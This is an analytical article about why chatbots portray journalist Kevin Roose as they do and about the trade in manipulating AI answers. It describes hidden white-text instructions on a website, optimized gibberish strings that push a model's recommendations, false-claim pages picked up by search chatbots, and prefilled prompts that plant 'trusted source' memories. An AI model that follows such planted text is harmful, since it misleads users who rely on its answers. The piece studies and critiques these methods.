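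How much a model draws on its memory of a person also depends on what else is in the prompt. For *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave those people the names of 995 public figures. All three models followed the text when it contradicted what the models had learned about the famous namesake. When the text left out the person's occupation, the correct answer was that the occupation wasn't stated, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for a made-up name. This increase occurred only with names the model recognized.

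A chatbot asked for its opinion of Roose is given no text about him, so without web access it must answer from memory. An audit that gives the model an article, like Finke and Casper's, could therefore miss an opinion that appears when a user asks about the name alone.

The models that score the answers can be biased too. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements. Without a named source, the models' average agreement was above 90 percent. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four, most of all for DeepSeek's own model. Roose's name could affect a judge model's rating of an answer about him in the same way, so auditors should replace it with a placeholder before the model rates the answer.

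### Calling up Sydney by name

Milička and Bednářová's collection of fables is the most relevant material for the imitation explanation. In it, the instruction "You are Sydney" was enough to produce a recognizable persona in newer models. One of the 12 models was the assistant version of Llama 3.1 405B, so researchers can test the Sydney persona on the model family that produced the rant, even after post-training.

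Claude 3 Opus often refused under the original Bing instructions but otherwise played Sydney without restrictions. Milička and Bednářová call the persona "Memetic Sydney" and don't expect it to match the original closely, because newer models have learned it partly from what other people wrote about Sydney. Any grudge against Roose in this version may come from retellings as much as from the transcript.

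Models can therefore imitate Sydney, but that doesn't establish whether imitation produced the hostile answers. In Marks and colleagues' formula, the instruction "You are Sydney" settles the persona in advance. Responses to it show something about how Sydney writes, but not how often Sydney appears when a user types only "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", Krueger and Osler's example question. Readers who sent Roose screenshots had presumably not told the chatbot to be Sydney, although whoever prompted the Llama rant probably had.

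The fables can't fill that gap, because no prompt was about a reporter. One topic was the model's own "situation", which gave Sydney a chance to complain, but combining that topic with the Bing instructions caused problems in every model. Milička and Bednářová leave it to others to measure how far the personas differ.

The collection includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, variants of which probably ran the original chatbot, and newer models trained after Sydney became famous. If the name "Sydney" changes the newer models' fables much more than the older ones', the newer models probably learned the persona from the coverage. If it changes both equally, the name may just suggest a person or the Australian city.

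### An audit of reporters

An audit of reporters could combine these methods. It would mainly compare reporters known for exposing a chatbot with similar reporters who never wrote about chatbot misbehavior. The matched reporters should have comparable employers and fame and, most importantly, should have received similar amounts of human criticism. Matching by fame alone would make the mistake that Peterson avoided with his news outlets. A short test beforehand should check that each model recognizes each name, because a bland answer about an unknown reporter shows only that the model lacked information.

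Every reporter would then go through four conditions:

| | Web access off | Web access on |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question ("Tell me about X") | The assistant's usual description, from its weights | The same, plus whatever the search finds |
| Leading question ("Why is X unfair to chatbots?") | How much hostility the wording alone can produce | What a suspicious user of a search chatbot would see |

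The leading questions need counterparts that lean the other way, such as "Why do people admire X's work on AI?" A model that agrees with both is following the user. It may also adapt its answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) identifies this problem in tests of political bias.

With web access on, the auditors should save every page the chatbot retrieves, then give the model the same pages with the reporter's name replaced by a placeholder. If the answer is still harsh, the pages are enough to explain it. If it becomes mild, associations with the name in the model's weights contributed to the harshness. The auditors should also count how many of the pages repeat the same report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two models became much more likely to accept a false claim about an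 invented person when they were given three reports of it instead of one, even with a note that all the reports came from one source. Such notes did influence Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single complaint about Roose that ten sites had copied might therefore sway one chatbot and not another.

The audit would need to cover several search chatbots, because a reporter's experience with one is a poor guide to the others. *Who Gets Named* (2026) asked four of them about local businesses, such as estate agents and insurers, and recorded whether each answer named an individual. The odds of naming someone were 11 times higher for Grok than for Gemini.

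The rarer hostility is, the more answers an audit needs to collect. If an assistant is hostile to Roose once in 1,000 answers, 100 answers will probably contain no hostility (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). It takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Collecting that many for Roose and each of 39 matched reporters would take 120,000 answers per model for the neutral question without web access. This is practical, since Wang and Song ran 121,594 prompts on each of their models. The other conditions could use smaller samples, because hostility should be more common there.

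The number of reporters is a harder limit. Suppose the auditors pair each reporter who exposed a chatbot with one who didn't, and the reporter who exposed a chatbot gets more hostile answers in every pair. If the coverage made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all n pairs agreeing, in either direction, would be 2 × (½)ⁿ. With five pairs that is 6.25 percent, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold no matter how many answers the auditors collect for each pair. Six pairs would be just enough, at about 3.1 percent, but only if all six agreed. Edwards, O'Brien, Piltch and Roose are four obvious candidates from the Bing episode, but it may be hard to find many more reporters whose names are as closely tied to a chatbot.

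To test Roose alone, the auditors could rank him among the 40 by how hostile the answers are. If he were no different from his matches, he would have a 1 in 40 chance (2.5 percent) of ranking first, so that result would be good evidence that the model treats him unusually badly. To connect this with Sydney, the auditors would also have to read the answers and check whether the criticism is about what he did to a chatbot or about his columns on cryptocurrency.

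## Attempts to change what chatbots say about a person

In the August 2024 column that set out his theory, Roose also described trying to make chatbots kinder to him. He used several methods to place text where chatbots would read it, and within days chatbots were praising him. The experiment had serious flaws, but it gives some indication of where chatbots were getting their answers.

### Roose's reputation cleanup

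Roose went to Profound, a firm that studies how chatbots portray brands. Bjarnason thinks, based on the column and the firm's website, that Profound sends chatbots many questions about a name, uses software to score how favorable the answers are, and checks which keywords and phrasings change the score. That would be much like the audit Buyl and colleagues ran on political figures.

Experts advised Roose to get positive information about himself onto websites that AI systems often use as sources, according to The Decoder. Bjarnason considers this hopeless for an individual, because getting into training data or ranking high in searches would take an enormous amount of authoritative writing. Roose found two easier methods.

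One method came from *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (Kumar and Lakkaraju, 2024), in which two Harvard researchers made a model much more likely to recommend a product by adding a string of apparent gibberish to its listing. Roose tried the other on his own website after talking with Mark Riedl, who told The New York Times that chatbots are "highly suggestible". He added white text asking AI models to portray him favorably. Human visitors could not see the text, but a chatbot could read it because software that reduces a page to its words discards the colors.

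Accounts of the column disagree about where the gibberish was used. According to The Decoder, Roose put coded instructions on his website along with the white text. In *Shady Firms Say They're Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things*, Harrison Dupré writes that researchers fed the sequences into a chatbot as a prompt. Text in a prompt affects only that conversation, so anyone else who asked the same chatbot about Roose would get its usual answer. Harrison Dupré also describes the sequences as a way to manipulate training data, but a prompt does not change a model's weights.

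The Decoder reports that within days chatbots began to praise Roose and left out the older negative coverage unless users specifically asked about it. It names only ChatGPT. The reply that begins "I love Kevin Roose!", which Bjarnason quotes without naming the chatbot, also calls him "indeed one of the best technology journalists out there". The word "indeed" suggests that the chatbot was agreeing with something in its prompt. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method makes a chosen opening more likely, so the reply may well have come from one of their sequences rather than from the white text.

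As a marker, Roose had also included in the hidden text a claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT repeated the claim but called it humorous and untrue. The Decoder suspected that a less absurd lie might have worked.

### Why a change within days suggests retrieval

If Roose's new text had worked by changing a model's weights, a company would have had to collect the page, train on it and release the updated model within about a week. Developers usually take far longer; Llama 3.1 came out almost seven months after its training cutoff. Companies adjust finished models more often than that, but they would have had little reason to train one on a columnist's homepage.

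A chatbot that uses retrieval only has to fetch a page again to pick up a change. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI search services handle web pages and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI store copies of fetched pages and may keep answering from an outdated copy for 30 minutes to a day or more. The services may have worked differently in 2024, but delays of that length would fit a change within days.

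The story about moon orphanages is stronger evidence than the timing. Roose made it up, and until his column came out, his website was presumably the only place a chatbot could have found it. ChatGPT must have read the hidden text, though it did not treat all of the text as true. The story does not show whether the other chatbots read the text, and they may have become friendlier for some other reason.

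The marker also stopped working once the column appeared. The Decoder and others quoted the claim, so a chatbot that mentions moon orphanages today could be drawing on a news story found through search or included in its training data.

### An attempt without a control

Roose admitted that he couldn't rule out coincidence, although the differences "felt significant" to him. On his current website, he says of the result, "It worked, sort of." The site presents his 2026 book, *The AGI Chronicles*, as an account of the race to build artificial general intelligence, based on more than 150 interviews, and doesn't connect it with his reputation among chatbots. His remark about "very intelligent, charming sociopaths", which CBS News used in the headline of *Kevin Roose on AI* in October 2026, was likewise about AI in general.

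An apparent improvement could be a coincidence, because chatbots' answers vary so much. In a hypothetical example, four chatbots each praise Roose in half of their answers and criticize him in the other half, whatever his website contains. Someone asks each of them about him once before the change and once after. Each chatbot has a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) of criticizing him the first time and praising him the second. The chance that at least one of the four seems to improve is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent.

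Roose decided to act after seeing hostile answers that readers had picked out for him. Because those answers were probably more hostile than usual, answers collected later would tend to be milder even if nothing had changed. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, and an update that week could have changed the tone of answers about every journalist.

Roose could have run a controlled test with little more than extra time. Over ten weeks, he could have shown the white text only in five weeks picked at random, while asking every chatbot the same neutral question each day. There are 252 ways to choose five weeks out of ten (10! / (5! × 5!)), so if the text had no effect, the chance that the five weeks with it would be the five most favorable is 1 in 252, or about 0.4 percent. He should have ignored answers from the first couple of days of each week, when a service might still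 be using its old copy of the page.

Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI share fetched pages among users, so a hundred people asking on one afternoon may all get answers based on the same copy of a page. Having more people try the question on the same day would therefore have helped less than it seems.

### What the cure says about the cause

Even if a well-controlled test had shown that the white text worked, Roose would not have learned why chatbots had been hostile. The text could have improved a chatbot's answers whether the chatbot had learned in training to disparage him or was repeating an angry essay it found through search. In the first case, the white text could have worked because text in a prompt can outweigh what a model has learned, as it did when Wang and Song gave ordinary people the names of celebrities. In the second, it could have given the chatbot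 a friendlier page to draw on.

The chatbots still brought up the negative coverage when asked about it, so they still had access to it, either in their weights or through search results. Roose had changed which material they used. If he had then turned off web access and asked again, and the hostility had returned, that would have suggested it came from the weights.

The episode shows that ChatGPT was reading at least one web page about Roose in 2024. This makes the retrieval explanation more plausible for some of the screenshots, but it has no bearing on the Llama rant.

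The speed of the change also counts slightly against the threat explanation, because it would be a little surprising for chatbots that had come to see Roose as an enemy to start praising him because he asked them to. But companies train chatbots to follow instructions, and a model could follow one about a person it would otherwise disparage. The speed is therefore good evidence about how the new answers arose, but poor evidence about what caused the old ones.

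### Ten coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju's experiment was much better controlled than Roose's attempt. They invented ten coffee machines and listed them in Llama 2's prompt, with details such as price, capacity and customer rating. The user asked for an affordable machine.

They tried to promote two of the ten products. The ColdBrew Master cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. The QuickBrew Express cost $89 and usually came second.

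To promote a machine, Kumar and Lakkaraju inserted a string of text into its entry and had a program revise the string repeatedly, favoring changes that made the model more likely to recommend that machine first. The finished string made no sense to a human reader. The program needed access to the model's inner workings, so they used a model that anyone can download. They cite earlier work in which strings of this kind also affected GPT-4, whose weights are secret.

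The ColdBrew Master reached first place after 100 rounds of revision to the string. Across 200 test answers, it went from almost never appearing to usually being the top recommendation. One answer called it "relatively inexpensive" and ranked it just above a machine that cost $59. The QuickBrew Express, which had never come first without the string, took longer. Its rank fell at first, then rose to the top within 1,000 rounds and stayed there.

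These results depended on the order of the list. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the machines before each answer, the ColdBrew Master's string improved the machine's rank only about 40 percent of the time and otherwise usually made no difference. The QuickBrew Express's string lowered that machine's rank about as often as it raised it. Strings the program developed on shuffled lists worked much better for both machines.

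### From a product list to a reputation

Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the model had already received the target machine's page, and they note that a seller would otherwise have no influence. Getting a page to the model is the hard part for a person on the open web. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) compared the pages that chatbots use with public search results for the chatbots' own search queries. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97 percent were missing from Google's top 50 results, although about half came from websites that did appear there. Even Gemini, which relies on Google Search, mostly cited pages outside the top 50. A chatbot could therefore miss Roose's homepage even if it were the first Google result for his name.

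If a chatbot reads the text on Roose's website, it will probably read other pages as well. In the coffee machine test, the prompt contained one entry for each machine and no outside opinions except a customer rating. A search for Roose may return pages from his critics, his employer and his publisher, and there is good reason for a chatbot to give less weight to what his own website says about him.

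Kumar and Lakkaraju also had an easier task, because they needed the model to put one name at the top of a numbered list. Whether a description of Roose is favorable depends on everything in it, including a sentence about sensationalism near the end. Getting a chatbot to open with praise would help, but it can easily praise someone's books and then move on to criticism.

Finally, the string has to reach the chatbot intact. Chen and colleagues found that search services rewrite the pages they fetch and often leave parts out. xAI reads only the first half megabyte of a page, OpenAI drops some formats, and no service reads content that appears only after a browser runs the page's JavaScript. A plain request like Roose's white text could still work after being summarized, but a string of gibberish probably would not, because its effect depends on its exact characters.

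This problem also affects people who defend themselves honestly. If someone publishes a careful rebuttal on a page built with JavaScript, chatbots may be unable to read it even though people can.

### The hot dog champion

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, changed what chatbots said about him without hiding anything. He discussed it in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Lily Ray, a search consultant, had told him that one blog post might be enough. He wrote an article for his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", cited a South Dakota contest that never took place, and ranked himself first. Some of the other journalists on the list were fictional, and the rest had agreed to appear.

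A man spent 20 minutes writing an article that falsely claimed he was a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude did not repeat it.

Like Roose's claim about moon orphanages, Germain's claim existed nowhere else, so answers that repeated it show where they came from. Germain's was believable, though, and The Decoder had guessed in 2024 that a less obvious lie might get past ChatGPT. His result supports that guess, although OpenAI had changed the product a great deal in the meantime.

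Bjarnason's point about volume does not apply when there is no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate. Germain did the same with an article about traffic officers skilled with hula hoops. During the interview, the host searched for the topic, and Google's AI Overview described two officers Germain had made up.

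Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that gave her first place in a later contest, in Paris, but a chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain doesn't remember whether it was Google's chatbot or ChatGPT. He says this happened because more pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC story debunking it. If he is right, debunking a claim can help keep chatbots repeating it. *What Drives AI Citations?* offers some indirect support, since it found that links to a page affected whether chatbots retrieved it, mostly for Gemini. Another possibility is that Google or OpenAI had become warier of hot dog contests.

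Her situation was closer to Roose's than Germain's was, because she had to displace an answer that several pages already supported, and Roose had to contend with years of coverage. Germain's success is therefore weak evidence that one flattering page could repair a well-known person's reputation, but much stronger evidence that one page could create a good or bad reputation for someone about whom little has been written.

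Google has since changed its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). Google calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that the earlier policies named neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode, although search specialists had been documenting self-promotional lists in AI Overviews since May 2025. Tests are needed to show how often manipulative pages still affect AI answers.

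### Tests of newer chatbots

Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, had foreseen tricks like Roose's. The Decoder reports that he compared the fight against hidden text to a cat-and-mouse game, like Google's long struggle with people who manipulate its rankings. Results from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026. More recent tests have had mixed results, and they concern propaganda, scams and agents' memories, not people's own websites.

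NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the most reassuring result. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, tested how AI systems responded to false narratives that foreign states had spread. Popular chatbots mostly rejected the narratives. AI summaries in search results did worse, but they also rejected them more often than not. State propaganda may be easier for chatbots to resist than a false claim about a hot dog contest, because journalists and fact-checkers have usually written about the propaganda already.

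A person who publishes a correction can't count on a chatbot to use it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several models about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, both before and after it had published its own articles on the subject.

Shopping questions show how chatbots handle pages whose owners have something to gain. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the company Podqi that asked chatbots about roughly 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky websites, such as sites impersonating real retailers, in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. Of the answers that included such a site, 57 percent recommended it and only 9 percent warned the shopper against it. Scam sites were most likely to displace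 smaller brands. Similarly, a columnist at a national newspaper is probably much better protected than a local reporter against attempts to change what chatbots say about them.

Unlike these tests, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) involved hidden instructions, although the instructions were in the stored memory of AI agents and not on web pages. When a planted goal was close in subject to the user's request, GPT-5.5 used it in 54 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 42 percent, and these were among the more resistant models. Goals less related to the request had much less effect.

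Hidden white text about Roose on his own website would be directly relevant to a question about him. But a model has more reason to rely on what it learned in training than on a stranger's web page, so hidden text on a page might well influence its answers less often.

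## The business of managing reputations with AI models

Profound was a new company when Roose consulted it in 2024. Harrison Dupré, summarizing his column, called its field a cottage industry. Two years later, investors valued Profound alone at $1.8 billion. Companies like it sell generative engine optimization (GEO), which some sellers call answer engine optimization. They change web content and where it appears so that chatbots and AI search describe or rank a client more favorably. Most clients are brands, but older firms that clean up people's Google results now offer similar services to individuals.

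### Sellers, clients and prices

Profound's valuation nearly doubled in 2026. In February, the company had fewer than 120 employees and raised $96 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Fortune's *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million* (2026). In September, it raised another $180 million at a $1.8 billion valuation, in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins. Its funding since 2024 totals more than $335 million, according to Stanciuc's *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation* (2026).

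Some of its rivals have raised smaller sums. AirOps raised $40 million in November 2025, according to Everything-PR's *AirOps* (2026), and Everything-PR's *Evertune AI Brand Index* (2026) reports $19 million for Evertune. Adobe completed its purchase of Semrush, which made its name with tools for ordinary search rankings, on 28 April (Adobe, 2026). The price was $1.9 billion, according to DesignRush's *Adobe Closes $1.9B Semrush Deal for AI Search Visibility*. Detailed's *How Startups & Digital Goliaths Use AI to Grow* (2026) estimates that more than 100 brands offer at least some AI tracking.

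Profound (2026) says it serves more than 700 enterprises, including over 10 percent of the Fortune 500. An earlier press release from Profound (2025) named US Bank, Indeed and DocuSign as clients. These are the company's own claims, and they show demand for its product but don't show that the product affects chatbots.

Basic tracking is cheap. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) lists HubSpot's tool at $50 a month. Pepper, which sells a competing product, lists Profound's plans at $99 and $399 a month and Semrush's cheapest at $165.

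Individuals usually go to reputation firms. Everything-PR's *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (November 2026) examined eight reputation brands, which belong to at most six companies. Only Status Labs, NetReputation and Erase.com advertised AI-specific services on the pages it reviewed. Some brands guarantee to remove a web page or refund the client, but none guarantees that a particular statement will disappear from a chatbot's answers. NetReputation says it cannot promise specific wording, lasting results or a timeline. Everything-PR has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs advertisements for 5W, a public relations firm that sells work on AI answers.

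Other firms make bolder claims. Clutch's *Reputation Pros*, a profile of a Miami firm that works for individuals, advertises a "99% success rate", which means little without a definition of success.

Advisers to the very rich are at the top of the market. Spear's, a British wealth magazine, surveyed 30 of them for *Deepfakes, chatbots and the new threats to a billionaire's name* (Alli, 2026). Charlie Bain of the firm Digitalis said that reputation work used to be all about the first page of Google, but that people are now just as likely to ask a chatbot. He still recommends accurate, recent content that ranks well, because chatbots draw on the same material.

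### From a list of questions to a placed article

The work starts with a list of questions, which for a columnist might include "Who is X?", "Is X a fair reporter?" and "Which technology columnists should I read?" Aleyda Solis' *How to Build a Representative AI Search Prompt Library* recommends covering different markets, languages and audiences, and checking whether answers are accurate as well as whether they mention the client.

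The choice of tracking questions can greatly affect the score. Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Whisperer*, replaced a few words in shopping questions and other prompts with synonyms. Some replacements raised the chance that a model would mention a chosen brand or other target by as much as 78 percentage points, and in one case a paraphrase took a model from never mentioning the target to always mentioning it. Participants in their user study did not notice the manipulation. The researchers were studying companies that supply prompts to the public, but a seller who picks the tracking questions can influence the score in the same way. A client should therefore settle the questions before the work begins and not let the seller change them partway through.

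Next, software puts the questions to several chatbots and repeats them on a schedule. Few sellers disclose how often. According to Pepper, Profound's $99 plan covers 50 questions and 1,500 answers a month from one chatbot, and its $399 plan covers 100 questions and 9,000 answers a month from three. Both plans work out to about one answer a day per question from each chatbot. Evertune says it samples each question up to 100 times per model.

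The software then records how often the answers mention the client, which sources they cite, and what tone they take. HubSpot scores tone from −100 to +100. van Lynden (2026), in *Reputation Monitoring in Search and AI*, proposes five checks before trusting such a score: entity, relevance, sentiment, accuracy and currency. The entity check would catch an answer about a different person with the same name. Accuracy needs its own check because a false answer can score very well. An answer that credited Roose with a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon would have received a high tone score.

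Sellers can use the list of cited sources to decide where to place content, but the list is an incomplete guide. Semrush counted an average of 15.4 sources per ChatGPT answer and 3.3 per Gemini answer, and found that chatbots often mention brands without citing them. The sources can also be obscure. The agency Seer Interactive tracked questions about itself for three months and reports in *How AI Highlighted the 1 Bad Review We Got in 24 Years* that business directories that once ranked on page four or five of Google appeared in 38 percent of the answers.

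Finally, the seller or client publishes new content. The methods Status Labs lists include writing content that models are likely to reference, putting it on "high-authority platforms" and formatting it as questions and answers. *How AI Reputation Management Works* (2026), a guide from Status Labs on the Cyprus Mail newspaper's website, may be an example. It praises firms "like Status Labs" for their methods. A chatbot looking for information about the firm could find the firm's own description of itself under a newspaper's name.

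### A better score without a better reputation

Suppose a columnist buys the plan with 30 answers per question. Each of the chatbot's answers to "Is X a fair reporter?" has a constant 60 percent chance of being favorable. In March, 16 of the 30 answers happen to be favorable. In April, after the seller has published some articles, 21 are. The monthly report shows a rise from 53 to 70 percent.

The standard error of the difference between two such months is

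√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.126

or 12.6 percentage points, so a rise of 17 points is well within the range of chance. A gap of at least five answers, up or down, has about a 24 percent chance of appearing when nothing has changed. If the columnist tracks 50 questions like this one, about 12 will move that far and about six of them will improve. The seller could put those six in a presentation without inventing anything.

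To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 60 to 70 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the columnist would need roughly this many answers before the campaign and the same number after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

At one answer a day, that would take almost a year on each side. The obstacle is time rather than money, since 706 answers cost about $47 at the per-answer price of Profound's $99 plan. The seller could use most of its monthly answers on a few important questions instead of spreading them over 50, but it would still need to collect them on different days because chatbots may reuse stored copies of pages.

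An average over all 50 questions would be much steadier. With 1,500 independent answers a month, the standard error of a change falls to about 1.8 points. To allow for updates to the chatbot, the seller should also track a few similar columnists who are not clients and subtract their average change from the client's.

### Tests of GEO

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a paper first posted in November 2023. As Rijo describes it, they collected 10,000 queries, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each, and had it write an answer with citations. They rewrote source pages in nine ways and measured how much of the answer drew on each page, giving more weight to text near the beginning of the answer. An unchanged page scored 19.3. Adding quotations, statistics or citations raised the score by 30 to 40 percent, and the best method raised it by 41 percent,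 which would be a score of about 27. Stuffing a page with keywords, an old search trick, lowered the score to 17.7.

Status Labs claims that its GEO strategies increase visibility in AI answers "by up to 40%", almost the same figure as the paper's. If the number comes from the paper, it was measured in a laboratory test of a 2023 model, not in work for clients.

The measure is a bigger limitation for managing reputations, because it captures how much a page contributes to an answer, not whether the answer is favorable. An exposé that supplied most of an answer about its subject would score extremely well. A well-reported exposé also contains quotations, figures and named sources, so the methods that worked best in the experiment would often add to a flattering page only what the critical page already has.

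The experiment also gave each page to the model, as Kumar and Lakkaraju's did with information about coffee machines. When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five sources competing for space in the same answer, adding citations raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115.1 percent and cut the first-ranked page's by 30.3 percent.

*C-SEO Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Haritz Puerto and colleagues, accounted for that competition by varying how many of the competing pages used the methods. It covered question answering and product recommendation, each in three subject areas. Most methods did little, and many lowered a page's ranking in the answer. Moving the page higher in the list of sources given to the model, which is what ordinary search optimization tries to do, helped much more. Any gains from the methods shrank as more pages adopted them. This test is more realistic than the original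 paper's, and it suggests that the 40 percent claim is a poor forecast of what a client would get when many competitors use the same methods.

Data from deployed chatbots suggests that the model's prior knowledge also matters. In July 2026 the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations. In 21 of them, according to Rijo, ChatGPT's first web search named a brand that the user had not typed. Brands named in its searches appeared in the answer 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is small, and famous brands would probably be searched for and mentioned more often anyway. Still, a new article on the web could not have prompted ChatGPT to include those names in its first search, because it had not yet retrieved any pages.

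A question about Roose already contains his name, but the words ChatGPT adds when it searches could also affect which pages it finds. A search for "Kevin Roose books" would return very different pages from one for "Kevin Roose Sydney criticism", so a seller who improves the results of the first search may not change an answer based on the second.

Some people in the trade doubt that placing content in cited sources is the right approach. In Near Media's *EP 276- GEO Is CRO* (2026), the marketer Ross Hudgens presents visibility in AI answers as a result of influence elsewhere, such as reviews and mentions by others. Seer Interactive's *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026) calls citation counts "chaotic" because they differ between chatbots and shift with each new model. Seer also cites a study that found even a thin profile on the review site Trustpilot gave a large advantage over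 having none, but Trustpilot paid for the study.

The BBC's hot dog test succeeded on a topic with no competition, and no comparable evidence shows that a seller can reliably improve the tone of chatbots' answers about someone as widely discussed as Roose.

### Influence on the next model

All these tests concern retrieval. A seller might also hope that placed articles enter the training data of future models, so that a chatbot describes the client more favorably even without web access. Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news suggests that this is possible in principle.

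A seller can hardly measure how placed articles affect a model's answers about one client. The articles have to get through the developer's filtering, and the developer then has to train and release a new model, which will differ from the old one in many other ways. By then, the client may have changed jobs, published a book or become involved in another dispute. If the new model's answers are warmer, the placed articles are only one possible reason.

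The seller could check whether a later model had learned something from the articles by planting a marker like Roose's, but preferably a true one, and asking the model about it with web access off. A correct answer would not show that the articles had improved the model's tone. To test that, the seller would need to publish articles about some randomly chosen clients and none about the rest, who would be unlikely to pay for the service.

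Status Labs says that clients often see the first improvements within three to six months, but this schedule is for general reputation work rather than AI answers. If a seller promises to change what future models learn about a person, neither the seller nor the client can check the result before the bill is due.

### Rules made by search and chatbot companies

The companies that run chatbots decide which pages their systems may use. Rijo reports that Google's guide to its AI features, updated in July 2026, requires a page to be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a short extract. OpenAI includes a site in ChatGPT's search summaries only if the site allows OpenAI's search crawler, the program that collects pages.

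These conditions affect reputations in a way neither company probably intended. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler, perhaps because it wants payment for its work, may remove its reporting from those summaries, while a reputation firm has good reason to allow the crawler. Someone asking ChatGPT about a businessman could then get his account of a scandal without the investigation that exposed it.

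A page that breaks Google's revised spam rules on manipulating AI answers can lose its place in Google's results. That is a real risk for a client whose name appears throughout such pages. But OpenAI and other AI companies do not have to follow Google's decisions, and an ordinary article written to praise a client is hard to tell apart from one by an admirer.

In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described a cruder method they called AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens a chatbot with a prompt already filled in. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts, from 31 companies, that also told the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. If a chatbot with a memory feature stores the instruction, it may favor that company weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

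This method affects only people who click the button, so it can't explain hostile or friendly answers given to anyone else. It would also be missed by a monitoring service that asks its questions from fresh accounts, because those accounts would not contain the planted memories. The recommendations made to customers who had clicked the button would therefore go uncounted.

### False claims, bad reviews and true stories

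The best argument for the trade is that chatbots do make damaging mistakes and the victims often have no other quick remedy. In *The growing threat AI chatbots pose to your reputation*, Ben Ullmann, who runs the reputation firm Sanctuary Counsel, told Maddock (2026) that chatbot answers can look well sourced, with links, until someone checks the sources. He added that newspapers have established ways to handle complaints, but it isn't clear how or whether such safeguards will work for chatbots. Publishing an accurate page about yourself is a reasonable response, and so is paying someone to make it machine-readable.

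A true criticism can also get more attention than it deserves. Seer complains that AI answers treated its one bad review in 24 years as a trend. Go Fish Digital, another seller, argues that pushing an old complaint down to Google's second page no longer works, because a chatbot may cite as many as 42 pages in one answer. Sellers profit from this worry, but it is plausible, because a chatbot asked for pros and cons has to find some cons, even if only one exists.

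Henry Sands of SABI Strategy Group told Maddock that he increasingly sees articles written specifically to damage someone, by people who know that AI systems will pick them up. If he is right, a target who does nothing lets the attacker shape AI systems' answers about them.

But the same tools also work for someone who wants to hide a true story, and the advice often sounds as if this were the purpose. "You cannot simply delete the bad," Alex Just, a lawyer at the firm Forward Global, told Maddock, adding that "you must dilute it". He recommends authentic material and contact with journalists, which are respectable methods, but dilution makes accurate criticism harder to find even when the added material is honest.

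Reputation firms were accused of much worse long before chatbots. Fortune (2016) reported suspicions that somebody was using fake lawsuits to get unwelcome news articles removed from Google's results. Publicity about the scheme threatened to draw attention back to those articles.

When a chatbot leaves something damaging out of an answer, the reader may never learn of it. Maddock reports that after Brooklyn Peltz Beckham publicly criticized his parents in January 2026, ChatGPT included the dispute in its description of him but not in its description of his mother, Victoria, who had not commented. Nothing suggests that anyone arranged the omission, but a client who wanted to hide a scandal would pay for an answer like this, which contains no false statement for a reader to notice.

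Disclosure would help, though less than it does in a newspaper, where readers can see an "advertisement" label and discount the article. A chatbot that summarizes the article may repeat its praise without the label. Chatbot companies could require their systems to pass such labels on, which seems more practical than trying to guess which articles are sincere.

Roose tried to change what chatbots said about him, but he has also spent years writing the kind of stories that companies and executives would like chatbots to leave out.

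### Corrections, data protection and defamation

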